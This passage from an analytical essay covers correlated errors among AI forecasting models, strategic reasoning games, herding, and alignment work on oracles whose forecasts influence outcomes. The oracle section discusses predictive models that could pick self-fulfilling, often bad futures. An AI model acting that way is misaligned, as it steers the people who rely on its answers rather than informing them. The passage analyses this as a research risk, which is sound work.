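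The third study compared the kinds of questions on which people and models were biased. Bias here is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points:

| Topic | Questions before / after launch | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
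| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' biases correlated at 0.87 with the crowd's biases from before the launch and at −0.28 with those from after it. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and suggests that forecasters may later have corrected for AI overconfidence about technology. The correlations cover only five topics, so a change this large could easily be due to chance.

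The shared-outcome problem also applies here. If unusually few of the 16 early technology questions came true, both the crowd and the models would look too optimistic about technology, whether or not one had learned from the other. About three-quarters of the questions in this study closed before the launch, so the models' column appears to reflect mostly the same outcomes as the crowd's earlier column, which alone would make the two more alike. Inheritance is plausible, but this study cannot distinguish it from the effect of chance in the outcomes they share.

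### Adding difficulty to the null model

To call agreement excessive, a researcher needs a null model, which is an assumption about how independent models would behave. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on the null model chosen. This criticism comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

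They took a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which

chance that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so a model can also be right by not choosing a wrong option. The method therefore accounts for tempting wrong answers as well as hard questions. They fitted the formula to the two leaderboards, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and measured how the remainders correlated between models.

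Models looked strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies, when every item was assigned the same difficulty. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On HELM, little excess correlation remained.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and judged that it was not a significant confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But they were asking whether difficulty explained the rise in similarity among more capable models, whereas Jo and colleagues were asking how similar models were overall. Difficulty could inflate the overall level of similarity even if it does not explain the rise.

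Jo and colleagues themselves show that the adjustment has a serious weakness. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method infers difficulty from how many of the tested models miss it, and the result depends on which models are tested. When they ran it on OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. Similarly, 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, looked independent when guessing whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, until Jo and colleagues added other kinds of programs.

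For example, copies of a single model that always give the same answer would all get a question right or all get it wrong. The method would then classify each question as extremely easy or extremely hard, predict every result almost perfectly and leave no remaining correlation. It therefore could not distinguish the copies from independent models answering questions of very uneven difficulty.

### Why the data cannot settle it

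Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any correlation. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 20%, and each is the only one right on another 5%. Each model is then 75% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6.25% of questions, so the 20% looks like clear evidence of shared error, but a flexible enough null model could account for it too.

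Now suppose the test has four hidden types of question. Both models are certain to be right on the first type, which makes up 70% of the test, and certain to be wrong on the second, which makes up 20%. The last two types make up 5% each, with only the first model right on one and only the second model right on the other. Every result within a type is fixed, so once the type is known, one model's result adds no information about the other's, and the two are independent. Yet the four types together reproduce the original record exactly. With m models there are 2^m possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so 2^m types are enough to reproduce any record.

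Nobody would propose such a null model, because it just renames each result as a kind of question, but less extreme versions also tend to shrink the leftover correlations. Jo and colleagues gave models several kinds of ability instead of one, and the correlations moved toward zero on both leaderboards as they added more kinds.

Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which common causes count as monoculture. If every model has learned the same myth from the web, a question about it is hard for language models but may be easy for a specialist. Someone who wants to know whether rival vendors differ can reasonably attribute the models' shared errors to question difficulty, but someone deciding whether to trust AI at all should not. Jo and colleagues recommend justifying the null model by theory, testing several reasonable null models and investigating any disagreement between their results.

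Jo and colleagues followed this advice on the two leaderboards. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the Hugging Face models formed two clusters. The clusters tended to match who had made the models, not which subjects the models were good at, such as mathematics or law. The researchers conclude that monoculture exists on that leaderboard. On HELM the models differed mainly in overall ability, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too alike for the method to detect their similarity. A proof in the paper supports the second possibility, since estimates of difficulty and ability become less stable as the models and questions become less varied. The amount of monoculture on HELM is therefore still unknown.

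### Predicting joint failure from other text

One way around this circularity is to measure similarity on a different task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the responses with a file compressor. Compressors shorten text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take up less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of x, and xy is one response followed by the other, the distance between them is

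[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

This distance depends partly on which characters a model uses and how often. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled ones did not predict. They call the result inferred generative-process diversity, meaning differences between the processes that produced the text, though it directly measures only patterns in the text.

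They then tested whether this measure predicted joint failure on ten unrelated benchmarks. Their baseline used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs with more distinct text patterns failed together less on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most distinct. Similarity of meaning by itself barely predicted joint failure.

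The baseline adjusts for tempting answers but only partly for difficulty, because it calculates how often two models should both fail from their overall error rates, as if every question were equally hard. Some of the excess agreement may therefore be ordinary difficulty. But difficulty that affects all models equally would raise the figure for every pair, so it would not easily explain why more distinct models fail together less often. This is reasonable evidence that some shared error comes from particular models rather than the test. The relationship is weak, though, and depends heavily on the scrambling step, since the unadjusted compression distance had a slight correlation in the opposite direction.

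### Averaging, switching models and feedback

The dispute matters more for some uses of the forecasts than for others. A forecast's error can include a part that all the available models share, a part that is particular to one model and repeated by all its copies, and a part that varies randomly each time the model answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the data to estimate all three. It uses 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and measures errors in powers of ten. Errors correlated at 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. If the models' errors are about equally variable, roughly 59% of the variance is common to all the models, 32% is particular to one model and 9% is random.

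After accounting for the question, the remaining errors in one model's answers were essentially uncorrelated, so 30 copies of a model count as independent by a difficulty-adjusted measure. But averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the model's answers had also been right on average for each question. Averaging doesn't remove a shared error, whether it comes from shared training, a misleading question or bad luck, so the raw correlation is the right one for judging how much averaging will help.

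Faulty answer keys explain little of this. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having the wrong answer, and removing them barely changed the pattern. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, different models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. The models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning, so the exact shares may not apply to the best forecasting systems.

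Shared error also affects forecasting models other than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models in the US government's COVID-19 ensemble. Within a family of similar models, errors often correlated above 0.95. The ensemble's error was 66% of a simple baseline's, barely better than the best single model's 67%.

Replacing one model with another changes only the part of the error specific to the model. The difficulty-adjusted correlation is therefore more useful for judging a replacement, as long as the comparison includes enough different models. If two vendors' models fail together only because the same questions are hard for both, a bank that uses one gains little protection by adding the other. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with separate teams of each model. But none of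 4,928 possible mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The gain may be larger among forecasters, since *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that less correlated models added the most to AI teams on Metaculus questions.

A source outside the group can help even with questions that all the models find hard. In Spiro's data, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. People who could follow the news evidently had little trouble with much of what was hard for those models.

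Both correlations are imperfect measures of shared error when forecasts move the outcome. The forecasters' average misjudgment of the risk pushes depositors toward a bank run. A raw correlation such as 0.77 overstates how much misjudgment they share, because it also counts errors caused by surprising outcomes. A difficulty-adjusted correlation can understate it. If every AI forecaster exaggerates the danger at banks with one warning sign, the adjustment may classify those banks as hard to predict, but depositors would still see the same inflated forecast from every system. The figure of roughly 0.5, from the comparison with the Metaculus crowd, is closer to measuring this shared misjudgment, though it describes three older models that had no access to current news.

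## What happens when forecasters predict each other's forecasts

Unlike a weather forecaster, a forecaster of bank runs has to take other forecasters into account, because depositors act on everyone's forecasts. In the earlier bank example, repeated corrections moved the published forecast from 4% toward 10%. A forecaster who expects the others to make the same corrections has to work through all those corrections before anyone has published a forecast.

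In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win picks the faces that other readers will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Keynes believed that some investors carried this reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree.

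### Levels of reasoning

Rosemarie Nagel turned the contest into a number game in 1995. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33.3. A player who thinks the others have reasoned that far picks 22.2. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule for a player who reasons k steps ahead:

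guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

The next guesses are 14.8 and 9.9, and the sequence approaches 0. That is the game's only equilibrium, since two-thirds of 0 is 0.

But 0 is a bad guess against real people. Nagel's players averaged 36.73 in the first round, so the target was about 24.5, and a guess of 40 would have come closer than a guess of 0. To win, a player has to reason slightly further than the others. A player who reasons much further can miss the target by about as much as one who doesn't reason at all.

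Language models often reason too many steps ahead. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models play the guessing game under the conditions of earlier human experiments (16 of them, according to HSE University). PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* reports that the models' average guesses in Nagel's two-thirds version ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, which is between two and seven steps by the formula. Among Nagel's players, 22.24 would have been an excellent guess and 2.80 a poor one.

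The depth of reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) found that its agents reasoned zero to one step ahead, less than people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, concludes that a model's size sets its depth, and that the model doesn't adjust it during the game by learning from its opponents. The main evidence comes from a different game, in which players pay into a shared pot. People pay in less over the rounds, whereas the models' payments stayed flat or rose. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may adapt better.

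Famous games are also a doubtful test, because models have read about them. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses games with unfamiliar payoffs. In one of them, the best choices at successive depths are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot find the answer by continuing a simple pattern. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, reasoned accurately through ten levels when the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to infer this from 30 of the opponent's past moves. They misjudged the opponent, though their choices were usually correct for the opponent they assumed. AI forecasters mostly face this harder task, since they can see competitors' past forecasts but not how competitors produce them.

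People also adjust their guesses when their opponents are AIs. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), players chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, and the strongest reasoners were the most likely to do so. Choosing lower numbers would have been a mistake if the models had reasoned only one step ahead.

### The bar that empties when everyone expects a crowd

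In Keynes's contest, a face that every reader expects to win does win. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described the opposite case, in which any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong. His example was the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. Each week a hundred people decide separately whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all forecast an attendance of 30, all 100 go, and if they all forecast 80, nobody does.

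They could avoid this by acting at random. If each person went with a probability of just under 60%, attendance would usually fall within about five of its average. Arthur's simulated customers instead each had several forecasting rules, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging the last four weeks, and followed whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance hovered around 60. Whenever too many customers relied on rules that predicted an empty bar, they filled it, those rules failed and some customers switched to others. The forecasts had to stay diverse for any of them to be useful.

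In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested language models in small versions of the problem, with three or four agents and room for one or two. The agents could not communicate, but they saw recent attendance. Too many agents went in 72.5% of rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had gone at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, the rate would have been only 26–31%. Mori and Johnson attribute the overcrowding to agents reasoning similarly about the same history, which leads them to make the same choice.

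The random baseline exaggerates the failure, because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own payoff. Each agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. With three agents and room for one, going and staying away score equally well when everyone goes half the time, and the bar is then too full in 50% of rounds. With four agents and room for two, the bar is too full in 57% of rounds when the two choices score equally well. Self-interest alone could therefore explain the smaller models' result. The larger models did worse than that, which fits the idea of synchronised reasoning, but Mori and Johnson did not hold all other conditions equal when they compared model sizes.

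Communication may help agents coordinate. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) let agents talk and form groups. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance among its 20 agents fluctuated only slightly above the limit.

### Rewards for agreeing and for differing

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a model in 2002 that covers both Keynes's contest and its opposite. Many forecasters estimate an unknown quantity, θ. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, and each forecaster also sees a private signal, x. Each signal equals θ plus an independent error with a variance of 1, so a forecaster's best estimate of θ is (x + y)/2.

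The forecasters' rewards also depend on how closely they match one another. A forecaster does best by reporting

(1 − r) × own estimate of θ + r × expected average forecast

where r is the weight on matching. A trader who plans to sell before the truth comes out has a positive r, because the sale price depends on what others believe. A contest with one prize can make r negative, because someone who agrees with everybody else cannot finish alone in first place.

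Suppose the others give the public signal a weight of w and their private signals the rest. In a large crowd, the private errors cancel, so a forecaster expects the average to be wy + (1 − w)(x + y)/2. Substituting this into the formula gives the forecaster's own best weight on the public signal:

1/2 + (r/2) × w

Here the regress can be calculated. With r at 0.5, a forecaster who ignores the others uses a weight of 0.5. One who expects the others to use 0.5 uses 0.625, and one who expects them to use 0.625 uses 0.656. The weights settle at 1/(2 − r), which is 2/3. With r at −1, the same steps give 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.313, and the weights settle at 1/3.

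A forecaster's error is w times the public error plus (1 − w) times the private error, so its expected square is w² + (1 − w)². The average forecast of a large crowd has an expected squared error of only w², because the private errors cancel and everyone shares the public error.

| | Reward for differing (r = −1) | Accuracy only (r = 0) | Reward for matching (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on public signal | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
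| Each member's squared error | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Large crowd's squared error | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Limit on effective number | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Each member forecasts best when only accuracy counts, but the crowd forecasts better when its members have a reason to differ. The crowd's squared error is four times as large at r = 0.5 as at r = −1, but judging forecasters one at a time would not reveal this because members are equally accurate at both values.

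The conflict arises because each member uses the public signal sensibly, but averaging their forecasts counts that signal many times. Ten forecasters share one public signal and have one private signal each. All eleven signals are equally good, so the best group forecast gives each a weight of 1/11. When each member makes the best forecast it can alone, the average gives the public signal a weight of 1/2 and each private signal 1/20. A client who buys a single forecast wants r to be 0, but one who buys ten and averages them would accept slightly worse individual forecasts to reduce the weight on the public signal.

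Morris and Shin's best-known result is that a public signal can make even the individual forecasters less accurate. For example, suppose the private signals have a variance of 1/16 and r, the weight on matching other forecasters, is 0.75. Without a public signal, each forecaster's expected squared error is 0.0625. If forecasters also see a noisy public signal with a variance of 1, one who cared only about accuracy would give it a weight of 1/17 and reduce the error to 0.059. But because they are also rewarded for matching each other, they give it a weight of 1/5, and the error rises to 0.080.

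This result requires fairly unusual conditions. A small improvement in an existing public signal does harm only if r exceeds 0.5 and the variance of the private signals is less than an eighth of the public signal's. The economist Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that public information is rarely so poor. His objection also applies to AI forecasts, which are now good enough that individual users should usually gain from seeing them. But the table shows a loss to the crowd even when the two kinds of signal are equally precise. The model also assumes that private errors are independent, which favors AI crowds because systems that share a base model are unlikely to have independent errors.

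### Oracles that predict other oracles

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have encountered the same regress in work on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle looks safer than a system that acts by itself, but people act on its answers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes consider a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, and their trades make either forecast come true. Requiring a true forecast therefore does not determine which one the oracle gives.

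Training on historical data may not determine whether a model allows for the influence of its own forecasts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that such a model has never seen its forecasts change an outcome, or fail to change one when they should have. A model that did allow for its influence, and that aimed at accuracy, would favour the self-consistent forecast that was easiest to get right. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the most predictable futures are often bad ones. People might not be able to escape a bad forecast even if they recognised it, since anyone who hears that prices will fall does better to sell, which pushes prices down.

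An oracle that has no model of itself can still make self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose such an oracle, A, knows that another oracle, B, is almost always right and that a bank's depositors will consult B. A searches for the most plausible account of the coming month. Accounts in which B is wrong seem implausible because of B's record, and so do accounts in which depositors ignore B. That leaves accounts in which B's forecast comes true after depositors have reacted to it. A reports one of these, and may set off a run without considering its own influence. This depends on how A searches. If A first worked out B's forecast from B's evidence and method, and only then worked out the consequences, it would not be choosing among self-fulfilling accounts.

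An oracle with information that another system closely resembles it can predict that both will give the same answer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it may then search for an answer that would be self-fulfilling if both gave it, which brings back the original problem. Rival forecasting products built on the same base model would be in roughly this position.

Another proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Its developers hide a small, random share of its answers until the outcomes are known, and they train it only on those cases. This would work for a lone oracle if the hidden answers stayed hidden. But Rubi and Johannes note that users might rephrase a question whose answer was withheld, and the oracle's answer to the new version could then influence the outcome.

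When there are several oracles, their forecasts still influence one another, even if everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast is based on the assumption that people will see the other oracle's forecast but not its own, so each responds to the other until their forecasts are consistent.

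The earlier example of the nervous depositors shows how fast the protection can fail. There the chance of a run is 4% plus 1.2 times the average forecast, up to 100%. Suppose n counterfactual oracles share this influence equally, and a hidden forecast simply has no effect. Each oracle then predicts a world that still contains the influence of the other n − 1:

forecast = 4% + 1.2 × (n − 1)/n × forecast

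| Counterfactual oracles | Each one publishes | Chance of a run once all publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% |
| 4 | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A single oracle predicts calm, but five make the run certain, even though each correctly leaves out its own effect and their total influence is the same. Two oracles would be enough to cause the run if depositors shifted their attention from a hidden forecast to the remaining ones. Developers could prevent this by hiding all the oracles' answers on the same occasions, but competing companies would have to agree on the schedule and give up using those forecasts.

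Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is not enough for an oracle to ignore its own output, and that it should probably forecast only worlds without powerful AI systems. Such forecasts would not much help someone asking about a market full of AI traders. Other researchers would change the rewards instead, for example with zero-sum scoring. All these arguments concern what training might encourage and do not establish how often trained forecasters behave this way.

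### A set of answers instead of one

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual forecast, which assumes nobody reads it, describes the wrong world once somebody does. Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answer will influence events and tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so it affects her chances. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct, although 80% is unstable because a slightly different announcement would move the actual probability further from 80%. An oracle that picks one of the three is making a decision about the founder's future. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule fixed in advance.

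A weak rule would require only that the true probability, after the announcement, lies somewhere in the announced set. The set containing only 10% passes this test, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have a choice. Heitzig therefore asks for more. Readers may narrow the set down to any part of it and act on that part. The set must contain every probability that could result, and nothing else. If f(C′) is the probability that results when readers act on C′, the condition is

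C = {f(C′) : C′ is part of C}

The empty set counts as a part, and f of the empty set is the baseline, the probability if the oracle gives no answer. Enlarging C can only add outcomes to the right-hand side, so by the Knaster-Tarski theorem the rule has a smallest solution. The oracle reports that solution, which leaves it no choice among solutions.

In simple cases, the set is an interval from the baseline to the point where repeated announcements would settle. This shortcut requires that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, that the response has no jumps, and that the reaction to an announced range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the numbers in it. For the original bank, the answer is 4–10%. If a depositor settles on any figure in that range, the resulting risk is between 6.4% and 10%, so the forecast remains correct. For the nervous bank, the answer is 4–100%,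 which reflects the danger of publishing but is too wide to be much use to a regulator.

The smallest set can also leave out important possibilities. In the startup example, Heitzig's baseline is 40%. Announcing 40% leads to a real chance of 31%, announcing 31% leads to 23%, and the sequence falls to 10%. The interval is therefore 10–40%, which omits the 90% chance that a confident announcement would have produced. Heitzig offers a wider alternative that includes every self-fulfilling answer, here 10–90%. A person still has to choose between the two rules, but can do so before any question arrives.

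An oracle also has to predict how people would react to sets it never announces, but it can learn only from the outcome of the set it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. With several oracles, the reaction to one set would also depend on the sets the others publish, which the paper does not address.

### Whether learners can come to predict each other

The models above mostly assume that forecasters know how the others respond. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn this by playing the same game repeatedly. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, and updates it after every round. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a grain of truth, the players learn to forecast one another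 and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

Even a tiny prior probability on the true strategies is enough. The limit on how far a market can fall behind its best trader applies here too, with that probability in place of the trader's share of the wealth, but there is no limit if the probability is 0.

A grain of truth is hard to supply because the players are all learning about one another. Each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and that strategy must be among those the others consider possible. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small case where this works. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each considers only strategies that cooperate until a set round, then cheat, and that answer any earlier cheating by cheating forever. The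 best reply to such beliefs is always another strategy of the same kind. But in larger classes of strategies, working out the best reply can require simulating an opponent who is simulating the player, and the calculation never ends.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the difficulty runs deeper. Consider matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent's next coin will exploit it, and an opponent who can predict that will change coins. For games of this type, Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet four conditions together:

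- **Learnability:** players learn to predict each other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class includes simple variations on its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the class has one that does not, and that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** every player has a nearly best reply within the class.

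The way around this result is to allow random answers. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle. An oracle, in the older computer science sense, is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A program can ask the reflective oracle whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p, even if the given program consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

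The oracle's freedom to answer randomly at the threshold prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be correct. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 then equals the threshold exactly, so a random answer is allowed.

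*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build a large class in which Bayesian learners can all assign some probability to one another. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Their class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the class. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because it lacks the purity that the theorem requires. The class includes a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each conflicts with this strategy at least once.

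With this class, learners in a known repeated game eventually play almost according to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care mainly about the current round, they choose almost as if by tossing fair coins. Each then predicts the other as well as anyone could, by forecasting 50%. Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know the game or even that they have opponents, if those players explore by sometimes acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis. A computer could approximate these strategies more and more closely, but it could never calculate how close it was. The theorems also don't limit how long the learning could take.

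*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent believes that another system resembles it, for instance because both came from the same base model, its own choice becomes evidence about what the other will do. Two copies can then cooperate in a game where, under standard theory, each should cheat. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's own answer would be a good guide to its rivals' answers, including their mistakes.

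*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a single ideal predictor in a world that only partly follows computable rules. Suppose every second digit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the others follow no computable rule. The standard ideal predictor can fail to learn this pattern, but the reflective version learns it. A rule that covers only part of the sequence can outperform the reflective version by only a limited total amount, which grows with the rule's length. For a 100-bit rule, the limit is about 69 units of logarithmic loss plus a constant. So a forecaster of this kind could learn the regularities in a market without having to predict all the other forecasters in it.

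Wyeth and colleagues' result on mutual learning requires every player to use the same reflective oracle. When several sets of mutual beliefs would be consistent, the oracle determines which one the players hold, a choice Heitzig does not want oracles to make. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture. Separately built AI forecasters have no obvious equivalent. Copies of one model may come closer to having one, but they are also the most likely to share errors.

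## Whether seeing other forecasts spreads information or copies mistakes

A forecaster can use its rivals' published forecasts even if it cannot work out how they reason. Those forecasts may reflect information it lacks, so moving toward them often makes it more accurate. But this movement, called herding, also makes its errors more like everyone else's. Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and one by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that a population can herd onto a wrong answer even if everyone reasons perfectly. In Banerjee's example, 99 of 100 people have evidence that one restaurant is better, but all 100 eat at the other.

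### How a cascade starts

Suppose forecasters take turns announcing whether they think a bank will fail, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. Each has one private signal that is right 60% of the time, such as a conversation with one of the bank's customers. Each hears the earlier announcements but not the signals behind them. A signal multiplies the odds of the answer it favors by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

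1. The first forecaster has only its own signal and follows it. Say it announces "yes".
2. The second announces "yes" if its own signal is "yes". If its signal is "no", the two signals cancel, and it follows its own. Either way, its announcement reveals its signal.
3. If both said "yes", the odds of "yes" are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. A third forecaster with a "no" signal cuts them to 1.5 to 1, which still favors "yes". It therefore announces "yes" whatever its signal.
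4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, faces the same odds and also announces "yes". So does everyone after it.

This is an information cascade, which *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines as the point where a decision no longer depends on the decider's own signal. If the first two forecasters disagree, their signals cancel and the next two start afresh. In any such pair, both are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and otherwise they split. Splits only cause delay, so the chance of locking onto the wrong answer is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. (Bikhchandani and colleagues had indifferent people toss a coin, which raises it to 37%.)

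On average, the cascade starts after fewer than four forecasters, and everyone after that follows the others. A group of a thousand would then be right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for one forecaster alone. A majority vote of 101 independent signals would be right about 98% of the time. Each forecaster in the cascade makes its best guess by following the others, but doing so hides its own signal from everyone after it.

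### What ends a cascade

The third forecaster's signal is lost because it can only answer yes or no, and it answers "yes" whichever signal it has. If it gave a probability instead, it would report 60% with a "no" signal and 77% with a "yes" signal, so the fourth forecaster could infer the third's signal. Honest probability reports therefore keep adding information. Rounding them does little harm. If everyone rounded to whole percentages, a cascade could start only once one answer was ahead by twelve signals, and it would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

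In the classic cascade, people see what others do but not the beliefs behind it. This describes people who act on AI forecasts better than it describes the forecasters, most of which publish probabilities. A bank depositor, for example, either withdraws money or does not, and the next depositor sees only the queue. But readers can infer a forecaster's new evidence from a probability only if they know what the forecaster had already seen. Two forecasts of 60% may be based on what two different customers of the bank said, or on one customer whom both forecasters called. Readers can tell which if the forecasters publish their evidence.

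New private information can also end a cascade. A newcomer whose signal is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which outweigh the 2.25 to 1 behind the consensus. If the others know that the newcomer is better informed, its dissent changes their minds too. Weaker information also helps if it keeps arriving. In the experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), people repeatedly guess whether an urn holds six red balls and four green or the reverse, and each draws a new ball every round, so the group can recover from a wrong consensus. But the paper cites a proof that, for rational players who look only one round ahead, adding members cannot raise the long-run speed of learning above a fixed limit.

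### Copying to protect a reputation

People in a cascade copy others to be right, but the managers in David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model copy to look skilled. Skilled managers in the model tend to receive the same signal, while unskilled managers receive noise, so agreeing with other managers is a sign of skill.

Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled and share one signal, while the others guess at random between two answers. A client who sees two forecasters agree, and does not suspect copying, should raise the estimated chance that each is skilled from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, that chance falls to 33%. The second forecaster therefore has a reason to repeat the first one's answer even when its own evidence points the other way. If both are wrong, the client can blame a signal that misled the skilled forecasters. That explanation is plausible only because skilled forecasters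 make the same mistakes, so their shared error encourages more copying.

Asking for probabilities does not solve this problem, because a forecaster worried about its reputation can distort a probability too. For AI forecasters, the motive would lie mainly with the companies that sell them, which may not want to publish a forecast that looks odd next to the others.

### Two experiments with people

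In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of figures such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. When students saw other estimates, their answers became much more alike, and the group's error fell slightly but not significantly.

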